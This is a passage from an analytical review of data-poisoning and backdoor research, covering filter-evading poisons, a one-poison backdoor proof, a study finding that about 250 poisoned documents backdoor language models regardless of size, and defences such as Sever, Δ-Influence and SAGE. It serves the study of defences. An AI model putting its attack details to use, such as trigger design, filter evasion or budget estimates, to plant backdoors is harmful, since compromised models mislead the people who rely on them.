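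They also tested how much damage remains after filtering with Sever, a defence that scores examples by how unusual their gradients are. Sever discarded as large a share of the data as the attacker had added. On handwritten digits with 3% poison, logistic regression lost 22.8 points of accuracy without Sever and 12.8 with it. When the researchers kept the poisons within the range of the clean data, the attack was weaker but harder to filter. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points without Sever and 9.7 with it, so the filter reduced the loss by only about a seventh.

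### Poisons that look normal

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* explains why filters can miss so much poisoned data. Some filters check a point's immediate surroundings, for example by discarding points far from their nearest neighbours. A few poisons placed close together have each other as near neighbours, so none looks isolated, even if the group lies far from the clean data. Other filters use summaries of the entire data set, such as the centre of each class. A small group of poisons barely changes these summaries, so the attacker can predict roughly which points the filter will remove and choose poisons that it will keep.

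The poisoned examples can also have low loss under the attacker's decoy parameters, so a developer who discards the examples with the highest loss after training may remove difficult clean examples and keep the poison.

With 3% poison, attacks of this kind raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite five kinds of data filter. The models were linear, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. The older attacks in the same comparison, which were not designed with filters in mind, all failed, so a filter's success against them did not show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

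The paper reports that stronger regularisation can make the remaining poisoned data more harmful, even though it limits how much any one example can change the model, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. A plausible reason is that a rigid model has to shift its whole boundary to accommodate an odd point, which a flexible model can fit without changing its other predictions.

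### A single poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to do harm. Earlier proofs assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or their exact distribution. In this proof, the attacker knows only the size of the training set, the largest length R of a clean input, the range of the model's outputs, and the architecture and training settings.

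The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier f that minimises

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y·(f·x))

where the sum covers all n examples and C sets how much they count against the penalty on large weights. The attacker adds one input x_p of length r, pointing in a random direction, with the label +1. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean input. Let c be the largest cosine between x_p and any of them. While f·x_p is below 1, the poison pulls the weights towards x_p with a strength of C·r². The penalty resists with less than 1, and the clean data with at most C·n·c·R·r. So the model must fit the poison if

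C·r² > 1 + C·n·c·R·r

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a large enough multiple of x_p to any input. If outputs on clean inputs never fall below −B, adding B·x_p raises the output to at least zero, so the model assigns the input to the attacker's class.

The proof allows r to be very large. With 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, c has to be about 0.09 for the guarantee to hold with 99% certainty. The poison would then have to be more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean image, so any check on input size would reject it.

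But if the attacker knows a direction that no clean example uses, such as a pixel that is always black, then c is zero and r only has to exceed 1/√C, however many clean examples there are. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned linear model then gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as the clean model. The two-weight model is an example, since only the poison had a nonzero value for the second input. The threshold doesn't depend on n because the losses are added up. If the developer averages them instead and keeps the penalty fixed, the required length grows with the square root of n.

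The proof for neural networks needs stronger assumptions. The layers must be very wide and have no biases, the weights must stay near their random starting values during training, and the attacker must know how quickly the output changes around the poison. Without biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten. Most networks in use do not have this property, which the proof uses to show that a large enough trigger overrides any image.

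In experiments on linear models and small networks, a single poison made the model give every triggered test example the attacker's label, and ordinary accuracy fell modestly at most. Poisons worked even when they were much shorter than the theory requires. When the task was to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image, although the trigger was about four times as long. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect the poison or the trigger.

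### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied much larger models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. To separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

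Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of 50 as a success.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

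The two-weight model suggests why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose training takes one example at a time with a step size of 0.1. Each encounter with the poison moves w₂ a tenth of the remaining distance to 5, so 22 encounters take it nine tenths of the way. Clean examples do not affect w₂, so it doesn't matter whether a hundred or a million of them come in between. With weight decay, the number of clean examples does matter. If every clean step shrinks w₂ by 0.1%, the weight levels off at about 2.7 with 100 clean steps between encounters, and at about 0.7 with 1,000. Diluting the poison therefore works only if something pulls the weight back, and clean text that never contains the trigger does so very weakly.

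Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. As the share of poisoned data varied from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs enough separate training steps to learn the behaviour. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result.

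The study does not show that 250 documents can compromise a finished assistant, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Writing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more poisoned examples. The developer in these experiments did not filter the data.

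### Easy and hard targets

When an attack targets a single input, its success depends on the input and the intended class much more than average success rates suggest. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the CIFAR10 training images using gradient matching. They targeted 100 photographs of planes, trying to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate over eight training runs was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks succeeded in all eight runs and 17% succeeded in less than 40% of them.

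Much of the variation in attack success comes from the target image. Xu and colleagues trained a hundred clean networks and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 planes classified most consistently, compared with 94% on the 50 classified least consistently. These groups are the two extremes, however. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between consistency and attack success was only −0.14, so consistency is a weak predictor of attack success for a typical image.

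A second measure also takes account of the wrong label that the attacker wants. The poisoning distance is the length of the shortest single step that produces it:

δ = smallest η > 0 such that the model with parameters θ_c − η · ∇L(x_t, y_adv, θ_c) labels x_t as y_adv

A defender can compute δ from a clean model without running an attack. Harder labels usually had a larger δ, but there were exceptions. For photographs of horses, the easiest wrong label had a larger δ on average than the hardest.

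Xu and colleagues then apply the threshold from Lu and colleagues to the parameters that this step reaches, and call the result a lower bound on the poison budget. For planes, it averaged 0.24% of the 50,000 images (about 120) for the hardest wrong label and 0.19% (about 95) for the easiest. "Lower bound" overstates the result, because it applies only to those parameters, and an attacker may be able to get the same wrong answer with others.

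Their tests with smaller budgets are more useful for judging the effect of poison that a filter misses. On photographs of dogs, 500 poisons succeeded 96% of the time against the hardest targets and 99% against the easiest. With 50 poisons, the rates were 26% and 66%. Removing nine tenths of the poison therefore protected most of the hardest targets but left many of the easiest exposed. However, the attacker had optimised those 50 images to work together, so 50 images left over from a larger set might be less effective.

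### Which poisons remain

A developer who has already seen the model make a suspicious mistake can search for its cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single misclassified test image. For every training image, they calculate an influence score, which up to its sign is

∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z_train)

This score applies Koh and Liang's formula to one prediction. On its own, the score finds poisons unreliably in deep networks, so the method measures how it changes when the test image is given a random label and blurred, rotated or recoloured. These alterations break the link between the image and the poisons that caused the mistake. If a training image's score falls sharply under nearly all of them, the method flags that image as poison. The developer then removes the flagged images and retrains the model.

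Li and colleagues tested this against three attacks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100: the white patch, gradient matching, and a faint pattern spread across the whole image. Attack success fell below 5% in all six cases, while the best of the other detection methods achieved this in three. But the method also raised many false alarms. On CIFAR10, it flagged about 3,800 images to catch the 500 with the faint pattern.

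The share of poisons the method found was a poor guide to whether it stopped the attack. It caught only 19% of the gradient matching poisons on CIFAR10, or about 97 out of 500, yet retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 403 poisons and left those 97 in place, the attack still succeeded every time. Removing four fifths of the poisons can therefore fail to stop an attack, depending on which ones remain.

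The first half of this comparison is less clear than the second, because the method had removed about 2,800 clean images along with the 97 poisons, and some of those clean images may also have helped push the target towards the wrong class. Removing only the 97 poisons would have been a better test of whether the other 403 are harmless. Still, the result agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that only a small fraction of the poisons in a gradient matching attack makes the attack succeed.

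To get rid of the faint pattern, however, the developer had to remove nearly all of the poisoned images. All of these images carry the same signal, so any that the filter misses can take the place of those it catches.

Li and colleagues also tried repairing the poisoned network instead of retraining it from scratch. Continuing to train it without the flagged images removed the attacks about as well as retraining did. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, in which continued training typically failed to undo gradient matching even with every poison removed. Pawelczyk and colleagues' limit on computation may explain the difference, as may the clean images that Δ-Influence removes by mistake. SSD and SCRUB also removed the attacks, but they lowered accuracy considerably because they treated the clean images among those flagged as poison.

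### Learning from verified poisons

The filter in *SAGE* compares each training image with the few that the developer has verified as clean or poisoned, using a network trained on a different data set to place similar images close together. The score for an image is

score = Σⱼ e^(s·simⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ e^(s·simⱼ)

where simⱼ is the similarity to verified example j, gⱼ is 1 if that example is poison and 0 if it is clean, and s controls how much the closest examples dominate. Suppose that s is 10, and that an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poison and 0.7 to one verified clean image. Its score is then 0.88. The filter fits no parameters to the verified examples, so it can work with very few of them.

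SAGE missed at most 20 poisons on CIFAR10, and with those left in the training data, attacks without triggers succeeded at most 5% of the time. This encouraging result is one of the few direct measurements of what a small number of leftover poisons can do. SAGE also did better than the defences it was compared with against four backdoor attacks that used correctly labelled poisons. The only one of those defences with a much lower attack success rate discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50%.

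Obtaining the verified poisons may be the hard part. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector has to examine about 500 at random to find five. The paper also cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of the correctly labelled poisons. The same study found that defences relying on a supposedly clean reference set collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing with a single poison among 100 reference images, so a few missed poisons can disable the filter as well as the model.

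### What a 99% filter leaves

A filter that catches 99% of poisoned examples misses, on average, 2.5 out of 250 and 25 out of 2,500. If it misses each one independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 250 gets through.

For the gibberish backdoor, either remainder would probably be harmless, since 100 documents were not enough. To have 250 left after filtering, the attacker would need to plant 25,000, a hundred times as many. At the average length that Souly and colleagues used, those documents would total 42 million tokens, or 0.016% of the largest model's training data. They cite an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.27% of a typical collection of training text by editing Wikipedia, so the filter would make the attack harder but still feasible.

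The filter can also discard clean documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million of them. A filter that wrongly discards 1% of clean documents would throw away about 2.6 million to remove about 248 poisons. Only about one document in a million is poisoned, so finding verified examples of poison by random inspection would be impractical.

None of these studies shows that 2 or 25 missed poisons are safe in general. The proof by Peinemann and colleagues rules that out for linear models, at least if the attacker can use an extreme input or knows a direction that the clean data leave unused. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250, or behaviours that might need fewer examples. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which poisons remained mattered more than how many. A filter leaves the poisons that are hardest for it to detect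 rather than a random sample, and whether those are also the most effective depends on the attack.

The assumption that each poisoned document escapes the filter independently of the others is also doubtful. An attacker may produce all 250 documents in the same way, so that a filter tends to catch all of them or none. A filter could then catch 99% of poisoned documents on average by stopping 99 attacks completely and missing every document in the hundredth. The average number left per attack would still be 2.5, but the developer who faced the hundredth attack would train on all 250.
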